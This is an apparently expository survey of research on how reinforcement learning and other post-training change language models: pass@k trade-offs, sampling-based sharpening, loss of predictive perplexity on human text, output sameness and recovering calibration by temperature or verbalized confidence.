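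Changing a few tokens can greatly improve a base model's accuracy. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. On 120 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the base model was right in 10.0% of attempts and the trained model in 19.3%. They then let the base model write, but inserted the trained model's first choice wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected about 4% of tokens, yet accuracy rose to 18.4% and the answers became almost twice as long. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised accuracy to 13.2%.

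### Many attempts at the same problem

Yue and colleagues compared what the two kinds of model can solve at all, using a measure called pass@k. This is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability s per attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − s)^k

A model can do better on one attempt and worse on many. Suppose a test has 80 ordinary problems and 20 hard ones, and training doubles the success rate on the ordinary problems but nearly eliminates success on the hard ones:

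| | Success per attempt, ordinary problems | Success per attempt, hard problems | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 1% | 24.2% | 98.5% |
| Tuned model | 60% | 0.01% | 48.0% | 80.5% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, in models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models trained by reinforcement learning scored higher at k = 1, but the base models caught up and usually passed them by the time k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine percentage points higher than its RL-trained counterpart at k = 128. In one of the researchers' own training runs, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

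With so many attempts, a model might reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are also unlikely in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests. The trained models still fell behind when sampled at a higher temperature that matched the base model's entropy, so lower entropy doesn't fully explain the gap.

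Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, meaning the base model predicted them well. They concluded that the trained model's reasoning paths were already in the base model's distribution. But this test used only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model per problem.

The finding that base models catch up supports the idea of selection, but their pulling ahead is a problem for the reweighting formula. With right-or-wrong rewards, the formula raises the odds of success on every training problem by the same factor, so pass@k could not fall for any k. The formula doesn't apply to most of the runs by Yue and colleagues, because they trained those without a KL penalty. But when they added a penalty with β = 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower. Something other than exact reweighting must cause the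 losses, such as the learning rule's tendency to favour answers that are already common.

By contrast, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on another model's solutions can teach a base model solutions that it would rarely produce by itself. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well ahead of its base model as k grew. Wu and colleagues trained one base model on the same data with SFT and with reinforcement learning, then gave each version 256 attempts per problem. SFT kept or increased the number of solved problems on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four.

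### Are the crossovers real?

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, re-examined nine public models trained by reinforcement learning, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Yang accepted a crossover only if the trained model was clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one. With answers capped at between 3,000 and 16,000 tokens, only one of the nine models met this standard. It did so narrowly, and its result was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

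The length limit also distorted the comparison, because unfinished answers count as wrong. At 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 30.6% of its attempts and its trained version in 12.2%. Yang therefore raised the limit to 32,000 tokens and used 1,060 new competition problems. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters then showed real crossovers, going from 8 and 11 points ahead of their base model at k = 1 to about 2 points behind at k = 128. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss. Yang also trained four versions of another small model by reinforcement learning. All four fell behind their base model at around k = 200 and were still behind at k = 4,096.

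The losses came from 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve. On these, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer, which was often the base model's most common mistake. For example, one base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Multiplying the odds by a common factor would have given both problems the same success rate. However, these were test problems, and the formula makes predictions only for problems used in training.

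### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning mainly makes likely solutions more likely, it should be possible to get a similar effect by sampling differently from the base model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by raising the probability of each whole text to a power α and rescaling:

p(x)^α / Σ p(y)^α

This is the reweighting formula with log p(x) as the reward and β = 1/(α − 1). Karan and Du used α = 4, so β = 1/3. The method therefore favours texts to which the base model assigns high probability, and it uses no information about which answers are correct.

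Lowering the temperature has a different effect, because it sharpens each token's probabilities separately. Suppose an answer can start with A, which has one continuation, or with B, which has three. The A text has a probability of 0.4 and each B text has 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, the model starts with A 31% of the time, because the B texts have more probability in total. With α = 2, it starts with A 57% of the time, because the A text is the most likely single text.

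Nobody can compute the sum over all texts, so Karan and Du approximated the distribution. Their program writes part of an answer, picks a random position, and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps or rejects the new version by comparing how likely the two versions are. It repeats these steps many times as the answer grows, generating about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

The table shows the share of correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and science questions (GPQA). The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems.

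| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's sampler | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, sampling the base model at low temperature achieved two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning, and Karan and Du's sampler achieved 87% of it. Much of the improvement was therefore available from the base model's own probabilities. But similar accuracy doesn't mean the distributions were the same, since with many attempts the sampler solved as many problems as the base model, while the trained model solved fewer.

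The result also doesn't extend to harder problems. Zhang and colleagues used the same method on AIME with two Qwen3 base models and found no consistent gain over ordinary sampling. On the 2024 problems, the smaller model got 9.6% right with the sampler, 10.0% with ordinary sampling and 23.1% after reinforcement learning. The approximation may partly explain this, since the sampler nearly doubled the share of AIME answers that never reached a conclusion. *Power-SMC* (2026) introduced a faster way to sample from the same distribution. It did at least as well as Karan and Du's method in 13 of 16 comparisons, but none of them used AIME.

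### Solutions the base model practically never finds

The best-known case against pure selection is ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual. Its developers reported that the trained model could solve problems that the starting model couldn't solve even with many attempts. *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA's report on a model from the same project, describes eight successive training runs on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Accuracy rose most on logic puzzles, by 54.8 percentage points.

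Wu and colleagues tested two ProRL models, allowing 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per problem. The second version solved 48 problems that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Some large gains in accuracy came from selecting answers the starting model could already produce. On one graph-colouring task, an earlier version was right 96% of the time and the starting model 12%, yet both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the earlier version still outperformed the starting model at the largest number of attempts.

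A follow-up, *BroRL* (2025), found that ProRL stopped improving with 16 attempts per problem at each training step, but that progress resumed with 512. More attempts make rare solutions more likely to be rewarded. The mathematics score rose only from about 62.1 to 62.9, though, and an average score can't show whether the newly solved problems were previously impossible for the model.

Researchers can rarely tell whether a released model's solution is new or was just rare in the base model. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an invented string-rewriting language, in which, for example, "dff" can become "b". The model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time.

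On the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, the base model failed every problem in all 1,024 attempts, so its average chance of success was probably below 0.01%. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules into one step, although its pretraining data showed rules applied only one at a time. This happened reliably only if the pretraining data contained chains of reductions, so the model was building on procedures it partly knew.

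Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same effect in Qwen3-4B on a task of simplifying logic circuits. The task had four levels with 40 problems each. The starting model rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts. The difficulty was somewhat artificial because it came from a limit on length. Still, the experiments show that reinforcement learning can make solutions common that the base model would practically never produce.

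This is consistent with the reweighting formula. Raising a success rate from 0.01% to 50% multiplies the odds by about 10,000, and at β = 0.04 the formula allows a factor of 72 billion. The formula describes the model that training should end with, not how training reaches it, so that model can give high probability to solutions that sampling from the base model would never have found.

### The dispute in late 2026

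Researchers still disagree about which effect is typical. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning improves arithmetic by changing the final output distribution rather than the model's internal representation of errors. The first claim seems too general, because Yang found no clear loss in two larger models, though Yang tested them only up to k = 128.

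The results may conflict because they depend on how well the base model already handles the task, as the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) suggests. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* by training a small Qwen model on easy problems, hard problems or both. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, pass@128 was 68.8% before training. It fell to 66.4% after training on easy problems and to 67.9% after training on both, but rose to 69.9% after training on hard ones.

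These differences are small, but longer training on hard problems made the pattern clearer. The model solved more and more problems it had never solved before training, while its overall pass@128 fell because it forgot how to solve easier ones. Such losses can hide the gains in a familiar subject like school mathematics, where the model has a lot to forget, but the gains are easier to see on an unfamiliar puzzle, where it has little to forget. This would explain why ProRL's lasting gains were mostly outside mathematics.

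Almost all the evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. In these models, selection explains most of the improvement on familiar problems, but not the solutions that training makes accessible or the ones that are lost.

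## Does a tuned model still predict text written by others?

Measuring a model's perplexity on text that people wrote is a direct way to check whether its probabilities match the frequencies of text. The better the model predicts the text, the lower its perplexity. Pretraining minimizes perplexity, so comparing a base model with its tuned version shows how much of this predictive ability remains after post-training.

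### Nine collections of text

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared how well base and tuned models predict text from nine collections. It compared Llama 2 with two models tuned from it, Llama 2 Chat and Tülu 2, and compared OLMo with a tuned version of OLMo. Three collections were typical pretraining text (Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers). Two contained papers and BBC news that appeared after developers had built the models. One contained instructions with answers, and three contained conversations with chat assistants.

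The tuned models consistently had higher perplexity than their base models. This is unsurprising on web pages, because post-training no longer rewards predicting them. It is more surprising on the conversations, which resemble the text that developers use in post-training. But the conversations still differ from that text. SFT normally doesn't teach a model to predict what users write, and the answers in these collections came from other people and other assistants. Even a model that had learned one assistant's style perfectly would predict another's badly. Li and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that tuned models are poor predictors even of the distributions they were trained to imitate.

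Perplexity also rises if a model is overconfident, even when it ranks tokens in the right order. To rule this out, Li and colleagues used LAMBADA, a set of story passages whose last word the model has to guess, and counted how many wrong tokens the model ranked above the right one. The average rose from 7.6 for the base Llama 2 7B to 10.0 for its chat version, and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70B models. Overconfidence alone can't explain this, because sharpening a distribution doesn't change the order of the tokens. The 70B chat model's first guess was right almost as often as the base model's (66.5% against 67.6%), so its ranking worsened mostly below the top position.

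Li and colleagues then trained the base and tuned models further on text from the same collections and measured perplexity again. The tuned models still had higher perplexity, even on the conversations, so a round of ordinary next-token training didn't remove the deficit. This doesn't show that the ability is permanently lost, because a model that starts behind and gets the same training may finish behind even if slightly more training would close the gap. A more informative measure is how much extra text the tuned model needs to catch up, which other retraining experiments, discussed below, help to estimate.

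### The same comparison on newer models

Newer models show the same pattern, often more strongly. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) gave models the start of a conversation and computed each model's perplexity on the next message a person wrote and on a message the model generated itself. The table shows their results on Reddit threads, with the base model's number first and the tuned model's second.

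| Model | Perplexity on people's comments | Perplexity on its own comments |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7 → 13.4 | 17.2 → 10.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 → 23.2 | 19.3 → 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9 → 32.2 | 16.5 → 2.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.3 → 86.0 | 21.2 → 3.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.5 → 129.9 | 23.3 → 3.8 |

A model that matched people's comments perfectly would have about the same perplexity in both columns. The base models come fairly close, with somewhat higher perplexity on their own comments than on people's. The tuned Qwen3 14B's perplexity is 26 times as high on people's comments as on its own.

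Part of the increase may be due to the prompts, because the base models continued the thread while the tuned models were instructed to play the user. The increase was much smaller on messages that people had written to chatbots. On one such collection, perplexity rose from 3.8 to 6.4 for Qwen3 14B and from 4.3 to 5.3 for Llama 3.1 8B.

*Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) scored models on plain text from books, web pages, code and papers, and also found that post-training made predictions worse. It reports a measure that combines a model's loss with the amount of computation it needs, and the loss can be calculated from that measure. For Seed-OSS, a model with 36 billion parameters, the loss rose from about 2.61 bits per token before post-training to 3.20 after, which corresponds to perplexities of 6.1 and 9.2. The tuned model is still a good predictor, since guessing evenly among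 all the tokens in its vocabulary would give a perplexity in the tens of thousands. But the increase of about 0.59 bits is substantial, larger than the 0.49-bit gap on the same text between the Qwen3 base models with 14 billion and 1.7 billion parameters.

Seed-OSS also has a base model pretrained without instruction data. Its loss was only about 0.002 bits lower than that of the standard base model, so a network can learn from chat-like text and still predict other text almost as well if it keeps training on ordinary text too. Yuan and colleagues attribute the larger declines in recent models to reinforcement learning, but they compared models only before and after all of post-training, so their results can't separate its effect from that of SFT. Outsiders can't make this comparison for some models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, because the developers haven't released the base version.

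Models can also be tested on text that records what people did. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants. In one experiment, the participant sees strings of letters such as "bunkpunk" and presses one key for an English word and another for a non-word. The model reads the transcript and predicts each key press. In almost every comparison, the base model predicted people's responses better than its tuned version. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the average gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These effects are small but all in the same direction, and the base models improved over the same period.

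Overconfidence doesn't fully explain this result either. Binz and colleagues found that tuning changed how often the models' most likely response was right, whereas overconfidence alone would have left that response the same. They also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's responses in such experiments, and it predicted responses in new experiments better than its starting model did. Post-training can therefore improve a model's predictions of people if the training data consist of what people did.

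Evidence from fiction is more mixed. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) had models write the next sentence of published short stories, then divided each model's loss on the author's sentence by its loss on its own. On stories from *The New Yorker*, this ratio was about 2.1 to 2.3 for base models, so even base models didn't match literary prose. The ratio rose to 3.9 for the tuned Gemma 3 4B but stayed about the same for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B. In the OLMo 2 family, it rose by 38% for the 7B model and 8% for the 32B model. The ratio can also rise because a model's own sentences become more predictable, so it is weaker evidence about human text than perplexity. Kang and colleagues found higher perplexity on people's comments for the same Llama and Mistral models.

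An average over a whole collection of text can hide improvements. *BehaviorBox* (2025) searches automatically for kinds of words and contexts on which two models differ. Llama 2 7B Chat had a perplexity more than 4 points higher than its base model's, yet it did better on 17 of the 26 kinds found. For example, it was better at predicting features of narrative style and conversational phrases, while the base model was better at predicting source attributions and the formatting of archives.

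### Confidence depends on whose text it is

Li and colleagues found that tuned models gave their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9 on text they had generated themselves. For base models, the average was well below 0.7 on both their own text and human-written text. But on human-written text, the tuned models were about as uncertain as the base models, or slightly more so, and gave slightly more tokens a probability above 10^−8.

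The collapse that Li and colleagues measured occurs mainly in contexts that the tuned model wrote. A uniform sharpening, such as lowering the temperature, would sharpen the model's predictions on any text. On text written by people, the tuned model spreads its probability about as widely as the base model but has a higher loss, so it must be putting more of that probability on the wrong tokens. This agrees with the LAMBADA rankings.

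Chat answers may be easier to predict than web pages for any model. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) controlled for this by giving different models the same texts. Five tuned models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. Entropy was lower still when the chat template marked the text as the assistant's reply. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no gap between the tuned Llama's answers and the others, so those answers were not just easier to predict. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

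Asvin G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to how the model responds to surprise. They added one token to a fixed context, varied how likely the model had considered that token, and measured the entropy of the next prediction. Entropy rose after unlikely tokens and fell after likely ones. Directly changing the model's internal representation of surprise also changed the entropy. The base model has this mechanism too, but in the chat format the tuned model's entropy fell even after tokens that were exactly as surprising as expected. Predictable text therefore makes the model's later predictions more confident, while unexpected words in someone else's text keep it uncertain.

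### Passages that recur across samples

Li and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts to see how this confidence affects whole answers. They set top-p to 0.9 for the tuned models and 0.7 for the base models, which gave both roughly the same variety of short word sequences. The tuned models still repeated far more long sequences than the base models did. For an average prompt, the most common sequence of ten tokens appeared in 60% of the tuned model's answers, and about a quarter of the answers shared a sequence of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence.

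Li and colleagues then lined up the answers with software that biologists use to compare DNA sequences. The tuned models' answers overlapped most at the beginning and the end. When asked about the differences between Python and JavaScript, a tuned model repeated several long passages word for word, in the same order, in nearly all of its answers. Li and colleagues call these passages anchor spans and suggest that they act as an implicit blueprint for the answer. The base model's samples had no such structure. Part of this contrast may come from the prompts, since a base model can continue a bare question with an answer, more questions or a forum thread.

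Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal state contains information about later tokens. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activations in layer 28 of 32 in Llama 2 7B to predict tokens up to three steps beyond the next one. The probe was more accurate when the tuned model processed its own text than when the base model processed its own. They attribute this to the tuned model's text being more predictable. A probe will do better on text full of stock phrases even if the model never looks ahead, so the result doesn't establish that the tuned model plans further ahead.

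When each model was given the other's text, the base model's states predicted the tuned model's future tokens better than the tuned model's states predicted the base model's. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the tuned model covers only part of the base model's distribution. Narrowing alone would produce such an asymmetry. For example, if the base model splits 70/30 between two options and the tuned model splits 95/5, the base model's average loss on the tuned model's choices is 0.40, while the tuned model's loss on the base model's choices is 0.93.

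### Does acting require a predictable future self?

Li and colleagues argue that a model can't be both a good agent and a good predictor of arbitrary text. A prompt leaves most choices open, and a base model samples from all the documents that could follow. One bad token can send the rest of the text off course, because the model continues from its own mistakes. If each token has a 1% chance of doing this, a 500-token answer stays on course less than 1% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, the answer stays on course 61% of the time.

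Planning also depends on knowing what will follow from a choice. Planning is useless if the next state is random whatever the agent does. An agent that can choose its next state exactly does at least as well as one that can't. Li and colleagues conclude that training for long, successful answers pushes a model towards passages that let it predict what it will write next. A model that predicts other people's text must instead preserve the real uncertainty about what they write. They suggest that a network of fixed size has to trade off these two abilities.

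The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises. "At least as well" includes equally well, so if ten outlines for an answer are equally good, choosing one at random does as well as always choosing the same one. Because a model reads what it has already written, it could pick an outline at random in its first sentence and then follow it. The rest of the answer would be predictable, but 100 samples would still contain all ten outlines. Planning requires only consistency within an answer, not the sameness across answers that the anchor spans show. In some tasks an agent does better by being unpredictable, as in the hide and seek game where tuned models did worse than their base model.

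The argument also concerns the model's own text and gives little reason to expect worse predictions of text written by others. A network that behaves differently on its own text, as tuned models do, could be confident on that text and still be uncertain on other people's. Limited capacity might prevent this, but Li and colleagues didn't test whether limited capacity causes the trade-off. A simpler explanation is that post-training stops penalizing bad predictions of ordinary text, so changes made for other reasons can make those predictions worse.

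A model trained only to predict a narrow set of answers would show much the same pattern without acting towards a goal. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) prove in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that when training with cross-entropy has converged, a model's average entropy on its training data equals its average loss there. If the model were too confident overall, scaling down its final outputs slightly would lower the loss, so training wouldn't have converged. They confirmed the match in pretraining and SFT. A model that has accurately learned a set of formulaic answers will therefore have low entropy on such answers. It will also repeat their stock passages, a probe will easily read its future tokens, and it will probably do worse on text unlike its training data.

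Results from the training stages of Olmo 3 32B support this alternative. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the base model was essentially no more confident on its own text than on other text. The effect appeared after SFT, but only when the text was in the assistant's role. DPO extended it to other formats, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards increased it. Because SFT trains the model to imitate fixed answers and doesn't score the consequences of its own choices, training to act isn't necessary for the basic effect. One could reply that SFT answers often come from other tuned models, so the imitation may copy predictability that training to act produced in those models.

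Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that tuned models settle on a topic early. When they asked for any food and an explanation of why it is interesting, the tuned model's 50 answers concentrated on far fewer foods than the base model's. When they forced the answer to begin with haggis, the rest of it had higher entropy than when the prompt asked for haggis. A disrupted plan could explain this, but so could a narrow predictor becoming less certain after an opening that was rare in its training data. Foresight also doesn't settle whether a tuned model still predicts text written by others, since a base model seems to need some foresight of its own answers to be calibrated on open questions.

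An experiment could separate the two explanations by training models on tasks with many equally rewarded answers and varying how much an early mistake harms the rest of the answer. If Li and colleagues are right, the models' outputs should narrow more when early mistakes do more harm, even if the starting model and the variety of good answers are the same.

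## Can prompting or rescaling bring the missing spread back?

A tuned model may have uncertainty that its samples don't show. In a reply under janus's 2022 post for Conjecture, Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, wrote that the goal for text-davinci-002 was to do what the user asked, not to sample from possible worlds. If a user asks whether something is true and the model assigns it a probability of 80%, the model should answer "probably" every time, rather than "yes" in 80% of samples and "no" in the rest.

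Every sample from such a model would be the same, but each would show the user how sure the model is. Sampling "yes" and "no" at 80/20 would serve the user worse, because it would be right less often than always answering "yes", and a single sample wouldn't show the model's confidence. On this view, one should look for a tuned model's uncertainty in what it reports rather than in how its samples vary.

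Christiano doubted that text-davinci-002 was good enough to do this and expected it to always answer "yes". Training on a reward model's scores can also teach a model to leave out hedges such as "probably". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored plain statements at 4.0, statements with an added expression of certainty at 0.8, and hedged statements at −1.9.

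Christiano also noted that a reward model scores each answer separately, so it can't reward a good mix of answers. Learning to randomize properly might therefore take orders of magnitude more labels. This would explain why tuned models are bad at picking random numbers even when users ask for them.

### Raising the temperature

Christiano guessed that much of the effect of fine-tuning resembles scaling up all the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Scaling them up is the same as lowering the temperature, so raising the temperature should undo that part of the effect.

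Rescaling largely restores the spread for multiple-choice answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF. Its confidence was badly calibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 mostly fixed this on three evaluations. A single number adds very little information, so most of what the repair needed must already have been in the model's probabilities.

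Changing the temperature can restore calibration only if, after post-training, the model is still right more often on the cases where it is more confident, and the gaps between its confidences must also be the right size. Suppose every question has two options, and a tuned model gives its first choice 99% on half of the questions and 90% on the other half. A temperature of 2.5 turns these into 86% and 71%. The model is now calibrated if it is right on 86% of the first half and 71% of the second. If those accuracies are swapped, no temperature can calibrate it, because rescaling never changes which of the two confidences is higher.

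Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, found that the shift in calibration after RLHF varies, and trained a small add-on to predict a separate temperature for each token. The add-on improved calibration by 10% to 50% or more over earlier methods on three benchmarks. Some of that improvement may come from what the add-on learned in training, so it is weaker evidence about what the tuned model kept.

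Raising the temperature helps much less with open-ended text. When janus raised it to 1.4 for the question "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002's replies hardly changed. At 1.9 they quickly became incoherent, but until then they still moved toward the conclusion that there is no universal answer.

Suppose a tuned model assigns 99% probability to one acceptable next token, 0.1% to each of nine other acceptable tokens, and a total of 0.1% to 50,000 unacceptable tokens.

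| Temperature | Favourite token | Nine acceptable alternatives | Unacceptable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1.4 | 81.7% | 5.3% | 13.0% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 3.4% | 84.7% |

As the temperature rises, the acceptable alternatives gain a little probability at first, then lose it to the unacceptable tokens, which are individually very unlikely but extremely numerous. At a temperature of 1.4, twenty tokens sampled in a row this way would all be acceptable only 6% of the time.

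Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, prove a similar result for a simplified model and argue that real text has the same structure, because few tokens are acceptable in most contexts. They also had Llama 3.1 models attempt 165 programming problems at temperatures from 0.2 to 2, and measured coverage as the gap between pass@100 and pass@1. As the temperature rose, the gap grew little or not at all before it shrank. Higher temperatures usually lower pass@1, which by itself would widen the gap, so this is fairly good evidence that raising the temperature added few new solutions. But Verine and colleagues didn't compare models before and after RLHF, so the result doesn't show whether changing the temperature could restore much of the variety lost in post-training.

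One could discard the unacceptable tokens before raising the temperature. If the program in the example kept only the top ten tokens, a temperature of 2 would give the alternatives 22% of the probability. But it is hard to know how many tokens to keep. Janus considered the related idea of reducing very high probabilities and pointed out that it fails in the middle of a word, where only one continuation makes sense.

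### Leaving out the chat format

Changing the prompt can increase variety more than changing the temperature. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five tuned models the same requests inside the chat template and as bare text. Across nine tasks, including story completion and book recommendations, the bare prompt produced more varied answers in 41 of 45 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B, the average embedding distance between endings for the same short story doubled from 0.19 to 0.38. Replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones increased variety only a little, and even plain labels for the user and the assistant reduced it. Raising the temperature added less variety inside the template than outside it.

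These comparisons didn't include base models, so they can't show how much of the original variety came back. Yun and colleagues came closer to showing this in another experiment. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 base model with SFT, using the template, and then tested the tuned model in both formats.

| Test | Base model | Tuned, with template | Tuned, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
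| GSM8K (mathematics) | 26.2% | 39.4% | 23.9% |
| IFEval (instructions) | 18.0% | 30.9% | 16.5% |
| WebQuestions (facts) | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.9% |
| WSC273 (pronouns) | 81.7% | 74.0% | 79.1% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 25.6% | 16.5% | 30.5% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 54.1% | 48.7% | 48.8% |

Without the template, the tuned model scored closer to the base model on every test, though the difference on MMLU was negligible. Removing the template undid most of SFT's gains in mathematics and instruction following, and most of its losses in answering factual questions. Much of the change from SFT therefore seems to depend on the template. However, models with similar scores can still have different distributions, and this model had no preference training.

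Calibration recovers much less. In the tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues described earlier, removing the template undid only a small part of the increase in ECE. Other format changes also give mixed results. Suppressing the visible reasoning of Olmo 3's Think model restored little or no variety on most tasks. Janus's Python prompt made text-davinci-002's random numbers fairly uniform, but the same code worked much less well in a chat. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sampling a model's reasoning in several languages raises the limit on how varied its answers can be.

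More variety can also mean worse answers. When a reward model picked the best of up to 32 responses to each of 805 requests, the templated prompt won more often than the bare one. A version that Yun and colleagues trained without a template did better still, and its answers were about as varied as those from bare prompts. This suggests that a model's answers can be both varied and good, but this version had different weights, so the result doesn't show what prompting alone can recover.

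### Asking how sure the model is

If Christiano is right, the most direct test is to ask the model for its confidence. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues did this with five tuned models in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023). For comparison, they also sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. The table shows the ECE on SciQ, a set of science questions.

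| Model | From ten samples | Stated, with one guess | Stated, with four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Asking for one guess with a probability helped little on these questions, and made both Claude models worse. Asking for four guesses, each with a probability, brought a large improvement. Similarly, Kadavath and colleagues had found that base models judged one of their own answers more accurately after seeing several others. Thinking of alternatives presumably makes it harder for a model to assign all the probability to its first answer.

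Since a model could get a low ECE just by always stating its average accuracy, Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate each model was on the questions where it was most confident. On SciQ, this measure stayed about the same for GPT-4 (0.820 from samples and 0.815 with four guesses) and fell for Claude 1, from 0.786 to 0.667. Asking the models for their confidence mostly lowered the scores without making them more useful for picking out wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, however, GPT-4's result rose from 0.462 to 0.619, so its stated confidence contained information that its samples didn't.

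Rescaling could not have recovered that information from the samples. If all ten samples agree, the estimated confidence is 100%, and rescaling with any temperature leaves it at 100%. After Tian and colleagues fitted a temperature to GPT-4's sampled confidence on SciQ, the ECE was still 0.165.

They also had models choose phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely", which are close to Christiano's "probably". When they converted GPT-4's phrases into numbers using a survey of 123 people, the ECE on SciQ was 0.148. When they instead converted each phrase into GPT-4's accuracy when it used that phrase on a separate set of questions, the ECE fell to 0.028. GPT-4 used the phrases consistently, but its accuracy with them didn't match the probabilities that people in the survey gave them.

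These models date from 2023, and the evidence on later ones is less encouraging. Stated confidence is an output, so post-training can distort it too. Leng and colleagues found that preference training raised stated confidence, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models favour answers presented as their own.

### Why annotators might cause sameness

The same approach can be applied to variety, by asking for a whole distribution of answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, derive their version from a theory about why tuned models collapse. They argue that people who compare answers prefer typical text, because familiar text is easier to read and seems more likely to be true. They write the reward for an answer y as

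r(y) = true quality + α × log b(y)

where b(y) is the base model's probability for y and α is the strength of this typicality bias. Putting this into the formula for the RLHF optimum gives a probability proportional to

b(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β)

When two answers are equally good, the formula in the earlier section preserves the base model's odds between them. Typicality bias raises those odds to the power 1 + α/β. If the base model splits 60/40 and α/β is 5, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, and the split becomes 92/8.

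For a one-token answer, this is the same as lowering the temperature. The temperature of 2.5 that Kadavath and colleagues used would exactly undo it if α/β were 1.5. For longer answers, the power applies to the probability of the whole text, and no temperature applied token by token can reverse that in general. The theory would explain why temperature works better on multiple-choice letters than on essays.

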